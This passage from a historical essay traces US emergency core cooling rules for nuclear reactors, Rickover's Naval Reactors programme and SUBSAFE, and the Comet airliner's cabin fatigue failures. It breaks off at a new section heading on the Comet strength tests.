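The AEC was poorly equipped to follow up these results because it had cut its annual spending on safety research for water-cooled reactors from more than $30 million in the mid-1960s to about $23 million, partly to pay for fast breeder reactors. Stephen Hanauer, who led a staff task force on emergency cooling, learned that Idaho Nuclear had dismantled the semiscale rig to build a better one and had no money to reassemble it. He asked, "Where else are we in trouble and don't know it?" Eight of the 12 researchers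 supporting LOFT were also about to lose their jobs.

For several months the AEC kept the results from the public and even from Congress's Joint Committee. The *Washington Post* published the story on 26 May 1971.

### The limits of June 1971

On 19 June the AEC issued interim criteria for emergency cooling, before Hanauer's task force had finished. A plant's owner had to calculate that in a loss-of-coolant accident the cladding would stay below 2,300°F, that no more than 1 per cent of it would react with water or steam, and that water would cool it before it turned brittle. Because of the semiscale tests, the owner also had to assume that all the emergency water injected during blowdown escaped through the break, a loss of a quarter to a third of the supply.

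These requirements limited how hot the fuel could run in normal operation. The AEC expected them to reduce the power of the two Turkey Point reactors in Florida by 7 or 8 per cent and that of Indian Point II by about 2 per cent. Reactors licensed before 1968, which had only rudimentary emergency cooling, had until July 1974 to improve it.

The NRC's history concludes that the AEC hurried mainly for political reasons. More than fifty applications were under review, some regions were short of electricity, and hearings in Congress were three days away. The criteria did not settle the argument. The Union of Concerned Scientists, which had begun opposing a plant in Massachusetts, said emergency cooling was "likely to fail". William Cottrell, who ran nuclear safety research at Oak Ridge, told the AEC that his staff doubted whether a 2,300°F limit would always prevent embrittlement. Their own results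 showed that cladding could turn brittle at much lower temperatures if it stayed hot for long enough. In December the licensing board for Indian Point II said it did not have enough information to grant a licence.

### The hearings

The AEC held one national hearing so that opponents would not have to repeat the same dispute at every plant. It opened in Bethesda, Maryland, in January 1972, ran on and off until the summer of 1973, and produced more than 22,000 pages of transcript. The Union of Concerned Scientists supplied the technical case for a coalition of citizens' groups, whose lawyer cross-examined engineers from the AEC and the manufacturers.

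Some of the most damaging testimony came from the AEC's own people. Morris Rosen and Robert Colmar, two members of its regulatory staff, had warned the task force in 1971 that the computer results did not define the systems' performance well enough for a clear basis for licensing. Philip Rittenhouse, who worked on cladding at Oak Ridge, named colleagues in the laboratories and the AEC who shared his doubts. Researchers from Idaho also criticised the computer programs. Alvin Weinberg of Oak Ridge wrote to the AEC's chairman that he distrusted elaborate calculations of complex situations when nobody had checked them against full-scale experiments.

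The manufacturers argued that the interim criteria were already stricter than necessary. They had long complained that the AEC spent too much effort on an accident that would never happen. Theodore Rockwell, who led an industry review of the research programme, had said in 1968 that nobody could simulate an instantaneous, complete pipe break because "things don't break that way".

Rockwell may have been right about pipes, but his argument did not help the AEC, whose staff could not rule the accident out. The critics wanted evidence that did not exist, and waiting for it would have meant no longer licensing reactors. The AEC kept licensing them but tightened the rules.

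### Five limits and a way of calculating

The AEC announced its decision on 28 December 1973 and published the rule a week later. The five limits are still in force in section 50.46 of the Code of Federal Regulations, *Acceptance criteria for emergency core cooling systems for light-water nuclear power reactors*.

| What the calculation must show | What the limit guards against |
|---|---|
| The cladding gets no hotter than 2,200°F (about 1,200°C) | Embrittlement, and a reaction with steam that feeds on its own heat |
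| Nowhere does more than 17 per cent of the cladding's thickness oxidise | Embrittlement from a long time at lower temperatures |
| The hydrogen released is no more than 1 per cent of what would form if all the cladding around the fuel reacted | A fire or explosion |
| The core keeps a shape that water can cool | Collapsed or swollen fuel blocking the flow |
| The core stays at a low temperature, with its decay heat removed, for as long as necessary | Overheating in the days and months that follow |

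The second limit addressed the objection from Oak Ridge. Cladding is about 0.024 inches thick, and the limit allows it to lose no more than about 0.004 inches to oxidation, whether it is very hot for a short time or less hot for a long time. Oak Ridge also helped set the first limit. Its researchers squeezed rings cut from oxidised cladding and found that rings heated above about 2,200°F could be brittle even when less than 17 per cent of the metal had oxidised.

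A temperature limit means little if the manufacturer can choose an optimistic way of calculating the temperature. The AEC therefore also prescribed much of the calculation in *Appendix K to Part 50* of the Code of Federal Regulations, which by an NRC count has about 40 required or acceptable features. Under the original version, an engineer had to assume the following:

- The reactor had been running at 102 per cent of its licensed power, to allow for errors in the instruments.
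- Its decay heat was 20 per cent higher than the values in a 1971 draft standard.
- All the emergency water injected during the bypass period was lost.
- The most damaging single failure had disabled part of the cooling equipment.
- If water rose through the core more slowly than an inch a second, only steam cooled the fuel above it.
- Once the cladding had dried out during blowdown, water could not wet it again until the core began to reflood, even if the calculated conditions suggested that it would.

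A simple example shows how such assumptions build on one another. Suppose that the hottest cladding is realistically at 1,000°F when the core dries out, that it heats up by 16°F a second, and that water arrives after 10 seconds. It reaches 1,160°F. An engineer then makes three pessimistic changes. Extra heat stored in the fuel raises the starting temperature to 1,100°F. The allowances for power and decay heat multiply the heating rate by 1.02 × 1.2, or 1.224, which makes it 19.6°F a second. Subtracting the bypassed water doubles the wait to 20 seconds. The temperature is now

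T = 1,100 + (19.6 × 20) = 1,492°F

The 2 and 20 per cent allowances come from Appendix K, and the other numbers are illustrative. The three changes would add 100, 36 and 160 degrees if made one at a time, or 296 in all. Together they add 332 degrees, because the faster heating lasts longer. In a real calculation, hotter cladding would also react faster with steam and heat up further.

This approach let the AEC set a rule, but the AEC did not know the true temperature, so it could not say how large the margin was. An engineer in 1974 could calculate the equivalent of 1,492°F but had no measurement from a nuclear core to show whether the realistic figure was 1,160°F, or whether some effect missing from the calculation made it higher than both.

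### LOFT arrives late

The AEC had planned LOFT in the early 1960s as a single destructive experiment. Operators would drain a 50-megawatt reactor, leave it without emergency cooling, and study the damage and the release of fission products. In 1967 the AEC changed LOFT's main purpose to testing whether emergency cooling worked. Phillips expected to run the first of those tests with a nuclear core between May and December 1971.

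The new purpose required a new design, and construction nearly stopped for two years as a result. Milton Shaw, who headed reactor development at the AEC, thought Phillips managed the project poorly and had not hired enough good engineers. He also insisted that LOFT meet strict quality standards. Phillips objected that these made little sense for a reactor meant to have an accident, but Shaw feared a faulty part could spoil the results. Tight budgets and the priority given to the breeder slowed the work further. By early 1970 Shaw's division expected the nuclear tests to begin in late 1974, but they began four years later than that.

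LOFT was not a full-scale test even then. Its core was about half the height of a power reactor's and produced roughly a sixtieth of the heat. But it had real nuclear fuel, high-pressure water and working emergency systems, and operators could open valves to imitate the complete break of a large pipe. The main large-break tests gave these results:

| Date | Reactor power (megawatts of heat) | Hottest cladding measured |
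|---|---|---|
| December 1978 | 25 | About 960°F |
| May 1979 | 37 | About 1,190°F |
| June 1982 | 36 | About 1,480°F |

All three temperatures were far below 2,200°F, and the emergency water reached the core. In the first test, the cladding was also cooler than engineers had predicted. They had expected it to stay hot until the core reflooded, but a surge of water through the core cooled the fuel within about 10 seconds. Appendix K did not let engineers count on such cooling during blowdown.

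The reactor was at half power in the first test, so that result needs some caution. The second test is a better comparison because its hottest fuel produced heat at close to the rate in a power station. In 1982 the operators cut off the main coolant pumps almost at once. This prevented the early cooling, and the cladding got almost 300°F hotter than in 1979. The early surge was therefore real but depended on how the pumps ran, so the AEC had been sensible not to count on it. Some engineers also suspected that the thermometers attached to the outside of the cladding had helped to cool it.

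Full-size evidence about bypass came from Germany in the second half of the 1980s. Engineers in Mannheim built a test plant with a reactor vessel and pipes of roughly full size but no nuclear fuel, and supplied steam from outside. In a small rig, steam rises all around the narrow gap and holds the water up, but in the full-size vessel most of the steam rushed towards the break while water ran down the other side. As a result, more water got through than expected from the small-rig tests. The AEC had been right that semiscale exaggerated the problem, although it had no measurements to prove this in 1971.

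### How much of the rule held up

The experiments supported the AEC's main bet that enough pessimistic assumptions would compensate for the effects it did not understand. Calculations for power stations under Appendix K often gave peak temperatures of around 2,000°F, hundreds of degrees higher than those in the LOFT tests. Later work also showed that the 20 per cent allowance for decay heat was much larger than the remaining uncertainty.

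At least one assumption in the original Appendix K was optimistic. It accepted the Dougall-Rohsenow formula for heat transfer, which in some conditions predicts more cooling than really occurs. The current version bans the formula in those conditions for models approved after October 1988. Companies could keep using it in older models until they made a change that significantly reduced the model's overall conservatism. The NRC was relying on excess caution elsewhere in the calculation to offset this known error.

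The oxidation limit came from tests on fresh cladding, but cladding absorbs hydrogen during years of normal operation and can then turn brittle with less than 17 per cent oxidation. In *Performance-Based Emergency Core Cooling Systems Cladding Acceptance Criteria* (2014), the NRC proposed new limits to account for embrittlement mechanisms that researchers had recently identified. The NRC has not put them into force, and the July 2026 text of section 50.46 still has the 1974 limits.

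The rule's largest omission was that it did little to encourage the study of small leaks. Owners had to analyse breaks of many sizes, but the largest got most of the attention because they usually gave the highest temperatures. In a small leak, the pressure can stay too high for the accumulators and low-pressure pumps to inject water, and the accident may last for hours, long enough for operators to misunderstand it. The single-failure assumption covers a pump that does not start, but not an operator who turns off a working pump, as happened at Three Mile Island in 1979 after a valve stuck open. LOFT's operators began testing small breaks later that year.

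### Using the margin

In September 1988 the NRC let companies either keep using Appendix K or calculate what would realistically happen. Those that chose the second option had to compare their model with experiments, estimate its uncertainty, and show a "high level of probability", which the NRC's guidance sets at 95 per cent, that the accident would stay within the limits. This was possible only because LOFT and other experiments had produced measurements to check the models against. Even so, most companies were still using Appendix K in 2000, when the NRC let them assume less than 102 per cent power if they could show that their instruments were accurate enough.

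At least once a year, a company using either method must report any mistakes in the model that affect the calculated temperature. If the mistakes add up to more than 50°F, the company has 30 days to report them and propose a schedule for a new analysis or other action. A plant's calculated margin can therefore shrink long after the plant is licensed.

A later petition asked the NRC to replace the temperature and oxidation limits with a limit on the share of fuel rods that could burst, 1 per cent in a small break and 10 per cent in a large one. It cited German practice. The NRC refused in July 2025, according to *NRC Says No to Nuclear Cooling Rule Changes, Keeps Status Quo* (2025), from the policy-tracking service PRIA.

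A year later the NRC itself proposed a larger change in *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*. It would let plant owners treat the largest pipe breaks as beyond the design basis and analyse them under looser rules. Owners would still have to show that the plant could cope with a complete break of the largest pipe. But they could use realistic values without adding a margin for uncertainty, assume that outside power was available and no other equipment had failed, and count on equipment not built to nuclear safety standards. The rules for smaller breaks would stay as strict.

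NRC chairman Ho Nieh said the wider package "strips out rigid frameworks and unnecessary conservatism", as Nuclear News reports in *A closer look at the NRC's reactor licensing revamp* (2026). The public had until 31 August to comment.

The safety argument for the change is reasonable, because owners could adjust equipment to deal better with small breaks, which are more likely than large ones. Owners could also use the margin to run reactors at higher power. The NRC acknowledges that this could increase the overall risk, though it would allow only small increases.

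The dividing line between large and small breaks depends on how often pipes break. In earlier work on the same idea, the NRC started from the break size expected about once in 100,000 reactor-years, then chose a larger size to allow for uncertainty. Operating experience and computer models were not enough to estimate how often pipes break, so in 2008 the NRC published estimates from a panel of experts.

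## The Naval Reactors programme and organisational discipline

The AEC's rules for emergency cooling dealt mainly with equipment. Hyman Rickover, an engineering officer in the US Navy, gave at least as much attention to the people who built and ran it. From the late 1940s until 1982 he led Naval Reactors, a joint office of the Navy and the AEC (later the Department of Energy) that develops the reactors for American submarines and aircraft carriers.

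Like the AEC, Rickover had no accident record to work from. In his testimony to Congress after the Three Mile Island accident, *Statement of Admiral H. G. Rickover, USN*, Rickover (1979) recalled that his engineers had started without standards, design guides or codes for naval reactors.

### A submarine engine in the desert

The programme began by studying reactors cooled by pressurised water, liquid sodium and gas, and dropped gas in 1949, according to the Naval Submarine League. The second nuclear submarine, *Seawolf*, used sodium, but its steam equipment leaked and Rickover soon replaced the reactor with a water-cooled one. Every American nuclear warship since has used pressurised water, so lessons from one ship have usually applied to the others.

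The programme built two copies of the propulsion plant for *Nautilus*, the first nuclear submarine. One went into the ship at Groton, Connecticut. The other stood inside a section of submarine hull at the AEC's Idaho site, where it first sustained a chain reaction in March 1953.

That June, engineers began a planned 48-hour run at full power. After 24 hours they had the measurements they wanted and proposed to stop. Rickover told them to keep going for as long as a submarine would need to cross the Atlantic, and the crew marked their progress towards Ireland on a chart. Carbon dust built up in the generators and some instruments became erratic. Worried engineers asked him to end the test, but he replied that if the plant had a serious weakness, this was the time to find it. The plant ran for 96 hours, long enough to complete the crossing.

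The run showed that the plant could operate under heavy load for four days, but not how often such plants would fail over years of service. It also came too late to protect the Navy's investment, because the prototype and the ship were built almost simultaneously, according to the foreword to the official history, *Rickover and the Nuclear Navy* (Duncan, 1990). A basic flaw would have left the Navy with an expensive hull and no engine. But *Nautilus* did not sail under nuclear power until January 1955, so the engineers had 19 months after the simulated crossing to correct the faults they had found. The prototype had the same design as the ship's plant, so it had a fair chance of revealing the kind of "apparently trivial" faults that worried Harvey Brooks about the Fermi reactor.

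### Ordinary water and heavy shielding

Rickover designed for the worst credible circumstances and distrusted statistical methods based on average or probable conditions. The AEC's reviewers shared this approach. He chose ordinary water as the coolant because industry had long experience with it, and he preferred materials that engineers had already used in similar conditions. His plants had to withstand expected disturbances without immediate action by the operator, and they relied as little as possible on automatic controls.

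He thought designers had to build in these margins from the start. If the basic design was too ambitious, they would have to add equipment to compensate, and the extra complexity would make the plant less reliable. His example was radiation shielding, which people kept asking him to cut. Removing 100 tons of it would make a typical submarine only 2 per cent lighter but expose the crew to ten times as much radiation.

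### One office for everything

Government usually divides a large technical project among several officials. Rickover compared this arrangement to a cartoon of a corrupt New York political ring, in which men standing in a circle each point to their neighbour. He persuaded the Navy and the AEC to put their parts of the programme under one person, who was responsible for research, construction, training, operation and repair. The present director, Admiral Bill Houston, still has "cradle-to-grave responsibilities" (Houston, 2025). Since 1982 the director has served an eight-year term, much longer than most naval postings.

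Long service was common lower down too. In 1979 about a quarter of the headquarters engineers had been in the programme for more than 20 years, and many of them therefore had to deal with the results of their own decisions.

This arrangement made it clear who was responsible, but the same office both developed and approved reactors, a conflict of interest much like the AEC's.

### Choosing and examining the operators

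Every operator trained for a year before joining a nuclear ship. They spent the first six months in a classroom, with about 700 hours of teaching and exams that had no multiple-choice or true-or-false questions. They spent the next six at a working prototype. Rickover refused to use simulators because a trainee who made a mistake on one could just reset a switch. By the end, each student needed about a thousand signatures from instructors and had to pass an oral examination in which any examiner could fail him. About 12 per cent of officers and 20 per cent of enlisted men failed academically.

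Operators had to requalify every two years, and an officer in charge of a watch had to stand at least two four-hour watches a month to stay qualified. An officer who wanted to become a ship's chief engineer took a seven-and-a-half-hour written examination, followed by three oral ones.

Rickover also interviewed every officer candidate himself. He said the interviews identified people with good grades who could not be trusted with a reactor. In the foreword to Duncan's history, a submarine officer who had known Rickover since the 1940s called the interviews abusive and said they seldom touched on nuclear engineering. The officer also thought the candidates Rickover rejected were as good as those he accepted. If so, the training and examinations probably did more for safety than the interviews.

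### Hearing about faults

The captain of every nuclear ship had to write to Rickover about problems with its propulsion plant. At the prototypes, his field staff, some of the contractors' managers and the senior naval officer each wrote to him every week. He also had representatives, known as "Rickover's spies", in shipyards and factories. Separate reports on the same work made it harder for any one person to hide a fault.

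In September 1954 a small steam pipe burst on *Nautilus* during tests at the dock. The shipyard had used welded pipe where the design called for seamless, and nobody could be sure where else it had done so. Rickover ordered workers to replace all the steam pipe of that type.

Before a new or refuelled ship could start its reactor, a team from headquarters spent several days questioning the crew and watching drills, and Rickover personally approved the result. Each crew then had an examination every year. From 1967, boards under the fleet commanders ran these examinations. This gave the boards some independence from Rickover, although their members had all come through his training.

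A system this harsh might also encourage people to hide mistakes. The Department of Energy's *Hyman Rickover and the Legacy of Naval Nuclear Propulsion* acknowledges that Rickover was "widely despised" in the Navy and the defence industry. In 2007, long after he had left, the Navy found that crew members on the submarine *Hampton* had skipped checks of the reactor's water and falsified the records. In 2014 it expelled at least 34 sailors for cheating on examinations at a training reactor in South Carolina, where the cheating had gone on for about seven years.

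### Shippingport

The Shippingport power station grew out of an aircraft carrier reactor that the Eisenhower administration had cancelled because of its cost. According to Holl and colleagues, the AEC gave the project to Rickover because this seemed the quickest and surest way to build a full-scale nuclear plant. Some people questioned converting a naval project into a power station that had no chance of producing electricity at a competitive price. Most of these doubts disappeared when Duquesne Light, the Pittsburgh utility, offered to provide the site, turbine and generator, run the plant, and pay part of the reactor's cost.

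Shippingport ran from December 1957 until 1982 without a serious accident, which is the best evidence that Rickover's methods could work at a civilian plant. But it was a single small station with a government-owned reactor, and it did not have to make a profit. Shippingport helped establish pressurised water reactors and uranium oxide fuel in the American industry. The utilities that later ordered much larger reactors adopted this technology but not Rickover's organisation.

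### The record and who has checked it

In 1979 Rickover said that naval reactors had run for more than 1,800 reactor-years without an accident or a release of radioactivity that significantly affected the environment. The Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program's 2025 report, the latest official one with a total, gives over 7,600 reactor-years as of December 2024, with 97 reactors in operation. More recent Navy wording, in The Canadian Record's *Texas Panhandle Native Retires as Navy Master Chief After 25 Years*, gives a figure of more than 7,700.

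If 7,600 reactor-years have passed without an accident, the same reasoning as for a hundred reactor-years rules out accident rates worse than about one in 2,500 reactor-years. In 1979 the record ruled out only rates worse than one in 600, and when *Nautilus* sailed it ruled out almost nothing, so the first crews had to rely on the programme's methods.

Most of the public evidence for this record comes from the programme itself. *Occupational Radiation Exposure from Naval Reactors' Department of Energy Facilities* (Mueller, Caskey and Tyson, 2026), the latest report on radiation exposure at the programme's laboratories and prototypes, is typical in that Naval Reactors staff wrote it and the programme's director approved it. The programme has had some outside scrutiny. Rickover said that the NRC and the ACRS independently reviewed the safety of his ships, but neither licensed them. Congress's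 auditors examined the programme's laboratories and prototype sites in 1991 and found no significant deficiencies.

Because so much about the ships is secret, outsiders cannot count near misses or check how the programme classifies them. Minor fuel damage at sea would be easier to hide than a large release in a harbour. A summary of Rickover's 1976 testimony in the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy's *Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program* (1976) includes the claim that no accident had damaged any fuel, but only someone with access to the programme's records could confirm it.

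The programme also had advantages that civilian plants lacked. Its reactors were much smaller. A reactor producing 100 megawatts of heat, roughly the size of a submarine's, has a thirtieth as much decay heat to remove as a power station reactor producing 3,000 megawatts. The programme had one customer, which wanted reliable ships and did not have to sell electricity. It was also well funded. The Department of Energy (2025) asked Congress for $2.346 billion for Naval Reactors in 2026, about $24 million for each operating reactor, although this also covers research and cleaning up old sites.

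In other ways the Navy's job was harder. Its reactors had to withstand battle shock and change power quickly, with the crew living close by. Designers therefore needed large margins, and a utility would have had to pass the cost of these on to its customers.

### The loss of *Thresher*

On 10 April 1963 the nuclear submarine *Thresher* sank during a deep dive off New England, killing all 129 people aboard. The Navy's court of inquiry thought a pipe joint in the engine room had probably failed, spraying seawater onto electrical equipment and causing the reactor to shut down. Without propulsion the submarine could not drive itself to the surface, and the compressed air system failed to empty its ballast tanks, probably because moisture in the air froze and blocked the lines.

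Bruce Rule, a Navy analyst who studied underwater recordings of the sinking, disagreed with the court about how it began. He argued that an electrical failure came first, which stopped the coolant pumps and shut down the reactor, and that there was no major flooding until the hull collapsed. The recordings are good evidence about the pumps but cannot show why the electricity failed, and the court's finding still stands.

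On either account, losing the reactor left the crew with few ways to save the ship, and Rickover's procedures for protecting the reactor made this worse. After a shutdown, operators had to close the valves that supplied steam to the turbines, because drawing more steam could cool the reactor too quickly. Restarting then took several minutes. Naval Reactors later changed its procedures so that crews could use the remaining steam and restart faster.

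Rickover told Congress that the loss of *Thresher* reflected poor design, construction and inspection throughout naval shipbuilding, not just one bad joint. This argument also drew attention away from his reactor, but he had a strong case. During the submarine's last overhaul, the shipyard had tested 145 pipe joints with ultrasound and found about 14 per cent of them substandard, yet it left most of the remaining joints untested.

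The programme does not count the loss of *Thresher* as a reactor accident, nor that of *Scorpion*, a nuclear submarine that sank in 1968 with 99 men aboard. This is defensible, because Navy surveys have found no sign that fuel has leaked from either wreck. But the classification covers only the reactor, and the crews' safety depended on the whole submarine.

### Could anyone copy part of it?

In December 1963 the Navy set up SUBSAFE, a programme to certify the parts of a submarine that keep water out and bring it back to the surface. Shipyards must have records proving that they used the right materials and tested the work, and auditors check those records. Between 1915 and 1963 the Navy lost 16 submarines to causes other than combat. Since then it has lost only *Scorpion*, which did not have full SUBSAFE certification.

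SUBSAFE is a clear case of rules written after a disaster. Submarine hulls and pipes already had a long accident record when *Thresher* sailed, but the shipyard had still not tested every joint. Rickover had demanded strict control of his reactors from the start, although they had no comparable record.

SUBSAFE's success also counts against one of Rickover's main arguments in 1979. He told Congress that each part of his programme depended on the others, and that nobody could keep the pieces they liked and discard those that were "too hard". He complained that people always expected him to have a "simple, easy gimmick". An admiral whose conventional ships kept breaking down had once asked him for a copy of a single procedure for finding faulty equipment, and it had not helped. Two weeks after this testimony, Joseph Hendrie, the chairman of the NRC, wrote to thank him for his explanation, "particularly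 the section on operator training".

Rickover was probably right that a checklist is useless to people who do not understand the equipment or will not stop work when they find a fault. But SUBSAFE used written evidence, independent audits and certification much as he did, without his interviews or one person staying in charge for decades, so a large part of his system could evidently work elsewhere.

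### Reliable organisations and normal accidents

Sociologists have argued since the 1980s about how far any organisation can prevent accidents. Charles Perrow, who developed his theory after Three Mile Island, thought serious accidents were inevitable, or "normal", in technologies where small failures combine in ways nobody foresees and spread before anyone can understand them. He argued that adding safety equipment may not help, because it gives the parts more ways to interact.

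Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and others replied by studying organisations that did dangerous work with very few accidents, including air traffic control and two aircraft carriers. They credited technical skill, close attention to problems and a willingness to learn. Naval Reactors has all of these, but it is an awkward example for them because their school also thinks experienced workers should sometimes get around foolish rules, whereas Rickover insisted on following written procedures strictly.

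In *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, Leveson, Dulac and colleagues criticise both Perrow and his opponents. Perrow's theory implies that airliners should crash often, but they do not. His opponents chose examples that were less fragile than they assumed. Air traffic controllers, for instance, keep aircraft far apart, which leaves time to correct a mistake. Leveson and colleagues argue that risk depends on the design, and that engineers can often choose a simpler and more forgiving one.

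Rickover's programme fits this view better than either of the others. Like Perrow, he distrusted added complexity, but he responded by simplifying the reactor and giving it wide margins, so that operators had time to use their training. The high-reliability school identifies reliable organisations by their long safety records, so it has more trouble explaining how a regulator could have judged the programme in advance. In 1955 an inspector could have checked the welds on *Nautilus* and examined its crew, but could not have known that the programme would go thousands of reactor-years without a reported reactor accident.

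## The Comet: a structural test that misled

De Havilland, the Comet's British manufacturer, tested the cabin well beyond what the rules required, but the tests misled those who relied on them. According to the Ministry of Transport and Civil Aviation's *Report of the Court of Inquiry into the Accidents to Comet G-ALYP* (1955), design work began in September 1946. British Overseas Airways Corporation (BOAC), the state airline, and the Ministry of Supply agreed to buy the aircraft in January 1947, two and a half years before the first prototype flew. The Air Registration Board allowed test flights under special certificates, and BOAC began trial runs in April 1951. The government issued a full certificate of airworthiness early in 1952, and passenger service began on 2 May.

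### A cabin stronger than the rules required

The Comet could fly at 40,000 feet while keeping its cabin at the air pressure of 8,000 feet. The difference between inside and outside was then 8.25 pounds per square inch, about 50 per cent more than in other airliners of the time. In the plain wall of a cylinder, this pressure produces a stress, or force on each square inch of metal, of

S = P × r / t

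where P is the pressure difference, r the radius of the cylinder and t the thickness of its skin. A thicker skin lowers the stress but makes the aircraft heavier, and the Comet had to be light to carry a useful load. Around a window the stress is higher than the formula gives, because the metal at the edge also has to carry the load that the missing metal would have carried. It is usually highest near the corners.

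De Havilland's engineers calculated an average stress of 28,000 pounds per square inch over the two or three inches of skin nearest a window corner. The aluminium alloy broke at about 65,000. The engineers did not trust any method of calculating the peak stress at the edge, so they relied on tests.

British and international rules required a cabin to withstand 1⅓ times its working pressure, or 11 pounds per square inch, without permanent deformation. The designer also had to make it strong enough for twice the working pressure, or 16.5 pounds per square inch, though the metal could be at its breaking point at that pressure. De Havilland designed for 2½ times the working pressure. It built a 26-foot test section of the nose and a 24-foot one from the middle, and tested the cabin to twice the working pressure. It also put the nose section through about 2,000 cycles at slightly more than working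 pressure.

The company had two reasons for these margins. Windows and doors had failed on earlier aircraft, and it wanted to be sure the Comet's would not. It also believed that a cabin which survived twice its working pressure undamaged would never fail from fatigue in service. The Air Registration Board and other experts agreed.

### Metal fatigue

A fatigue crack usually starts at a hole, a scratch or a flaw, and grows a little with each cycle of loading until the remaining metal can't carry the load. The closer the stress is to the metal's breaking stress, the fewer cycles the metal survives. Steel can withstand repeated loads indefinitely if they are small enough, but aluminium alloys generally cannot.

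Parts made to the same drawing also vary widely in how long they last, which engineers call scatter. At high stress, the most durable part in a large batch may last at least nine times as long as the weakest. A single test cannot show where in that range the tested part falls.

Between 1949 and 1951, aircraft designers learned that gusts could wear out a wing, after the wings of some transport aircraft failed unexpectedly early. They began testing wings with repeated loads, and de Havilland did this for the Comet. But a cabin goes through only one large pressure cycle per flight, while a wing meets many gusts, and until about mid-1952 nobody realised that cabins might need such tests too.

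By then the Comet was in service. R. H. T. Harper, de Havilland's chief structural engineer, came across the problem through a government committee on military transports. In October 1952 the committee drafted a requirement for 10,000 repeated loadings, and in June 1953 the Air Registration Board proposed 15,000 for civil aircraft.

That July, de Havilland began repeatedly applying the working pressure to the nose section it had used for the strength tests. By September the section had survived 18,000 cycles, including the earlier 2,000. Then a crack started from a small defect in the skin at the corner of a window. The company hoped that each Comet would make about 10,000 flights over ten years, and none had yet made more than about 800. Its engineers concluded that the cabin was safe by an ample margin.

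### Elba and Naples

On 10 January 1954 the BOAC Comet G-ALYP, known as Yoke Peter, took off from Rome for London. About 20 minutes later, as it climbed through about 27,000 feet in good weather, its crew's radio message to another BOAC aircraft stopped mid-sentence. The Comet fell into the sea off Elba, and all 35 people aboard died.

BOAC suspended its Comet services the next day. A committee of engineers from BOAC, de Havilland and the Air Registration Board, led by BOAC's Charles Abell, then considered possible causes of the accident, including vibrating control surfaces, faulty controls, gusts, fire, a burst window and wing fatigue. Wing fatigue was a real concern because a prototype's wing had recently cracked in a test after the equivalent of 6,700 flying hours. The committee had no reason to suspect the main structure of the cabin, and de Havilland's designers still thought that the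 18,000 cycles had proved it sound.

The committee considered fire the most likely cause and recommended many modifications, including steel plates around the engines in case a turbine blade broke. Lord Brabazon, the chairman of the Air Registration Board, told the minister that the changes covered "every possibility that imagination has suggested". The Air Safety Board, a separate advisory body, acknowledged that nobody had found a satisfactory cause, but it too recommended returning the Comet to normal service. Comets resumed passenger flights on 23 March.

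Sixteen days later, on 8 April, another Comet disappeared near the top of its climb on a flight from Rome to Cairo. The aircraft, G-ALYY or Yoke Yoke, was on charter to South African Airways. It crashed into deep water off Naples, killing all 21 people aboard. BOAC stopped flying its Comets at once, and on 12 April the government announced that it had withdrawn their certificates.

Lord Cohen, the judge who led the inquiry, blamed nobody for resuming flights in March. He reasoned that airlines and governments did not normally ground a whole type after one unexplained accident, and that the engineers had dealt with every danger they then thought serious. He described the custom fairly, but the decision was riskier than his account suggests. The airline had already grounded its Comets and could have waited while the Navy recovered more wreckage. The Navy raised the front of Yoke Peter's cabin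 on 3 April, 11 days after flights resumed. The modifications addressed only the causes that the committee took seriously, and it had largely dismissed the actual cause because of the 1953 test.

Strength tests on the aircraft had not revealed the danger either. Engineers had pressurised Yoke Peter's cabin to 11 pounds per square inch in November 1953, after a door repair, and Yoke Yoke's in February 1954. Both cabins passed, but each aircraft was lost within about two months of its test.

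### The tank at Farnborough

After the second accident, the government asked Arnold Hall, director of the Royal Aircraft Establishment at Farnborough, to investigate. The two accidents were very similar, and the modifications made after Elba seemed to rule out many causes other than fatigue. On 18 April Hall decided to test a whole cabin for fatigue.

Engineers put the cabin of G-ALYU, or Yoke Uncle, a Comet that had already made 1,230 pressurised flights, in a specially built tank of water. Water barely compresses, so a cabin full of it splits open quite gently. A cabin full of air at the same pressure would have exploded with the force of a 500-pound bomb and destroyed the evidence. The engineers filled the cabin and the tank together so that the weight of the water did not strain the structure.

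They began testing in early June, about seven weeks after Hall's decision. To imitate a flight, they pumped extra water into the cabin to raise the pressure, bent the wings up and down as gusts would, and then released the pressure. About once every 1,000 cycles, they raised the pressure to 11 pounds per square inch to check the cabin's strength.

The cabin burst during one of the strength checks, after 1,830 simulated flights and 3,060 flights in all. The failure began at the corner of a left-side escape-hatch window. Algae from the water had stained part of the crack, which showed that it had been open for several cycles before it suddenly spread. The result probably overstated the cabin's life, because the tank did not reproduce engine vibration and some other loads. Percy Walker, who led the structures work at Farnborough, suggested that the test's total of 3,060 flights might be equivalent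 to about 2,500 in service.

| Cabin | Highest pressure it had taken before the final cycles | Pressure cycles completed | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| De Havilland's nose section | Twice working pressure | 18,000 | Cracked at a window corner |
| Yoke Uncle | 1⅓ times | 3,060 | Burst at a window corner |
| Yoke Peter | 1⅓ times | 1,290 | Broke up near Elba |
| Yoke Yoke | 1⅓ times | 900 | Lost near Naples |

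### Matching the wreckage

The tank test showed that a Comet's cabin could burst from fatigue, but the investigators needed the wreckage to show that Yoke Peter's had. The Navy searched the seabed with television cameras, which no one had used for this purpose before, and by the end of August had recovered about 70 per cent of the aircraft's structure.

Pieces of the cabin wall left scratches and smears of paint on the left wing. The pattern was possible only if the wing was still whole when the pieces hit it, so the cabin must have broken first. Engineers at Farnborough built wooden models that would break up in the way they suspected the aircraft had, and released them from a balloon. The pieces fell in a pattern that matched the wreckage. De Havilland's engine company swung a running engine like a pendulum and reproduced the damage found in Yoke Peter's engines. The company concluded that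 the damage came from the wing suddenly pitching over after the cabin burst.

The best evidence was a piece of cabin roof that an Italian fishing boat recovered in August. It contained two small windows that covered radio aerials, and a split had run along the roof through their corners. Experts found signs of fatigue at the edge of a bolt hole near one corner, where Cohen thought the break had probably started. Yoke Uncle had failed at a different window, but for the same reason. Stress was high around all such openings, and any small flaw there could start a crack.

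Walter Tye, the Air Registration Board's chief technical officer, had some doubts about the fatigue explanation. If about 3,000 flights was an average life for a Comet cabin, he thought it unlikely that two others had failed at about 1,000. Walker replied that the three lives differed by a factor of just over three, well within normal scatter. Tye could not suggest another cause and agreed that ruling out every alternative would make fatigue the most probable one. The wreckage shows fairly conclusively that fatigue destroyed Yoke Peter. No one could recover enough of Yoke Yoke to be sure, and Cohen said only that its loss might have had the same cause.

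### How the strength test spoiled the fatigue test

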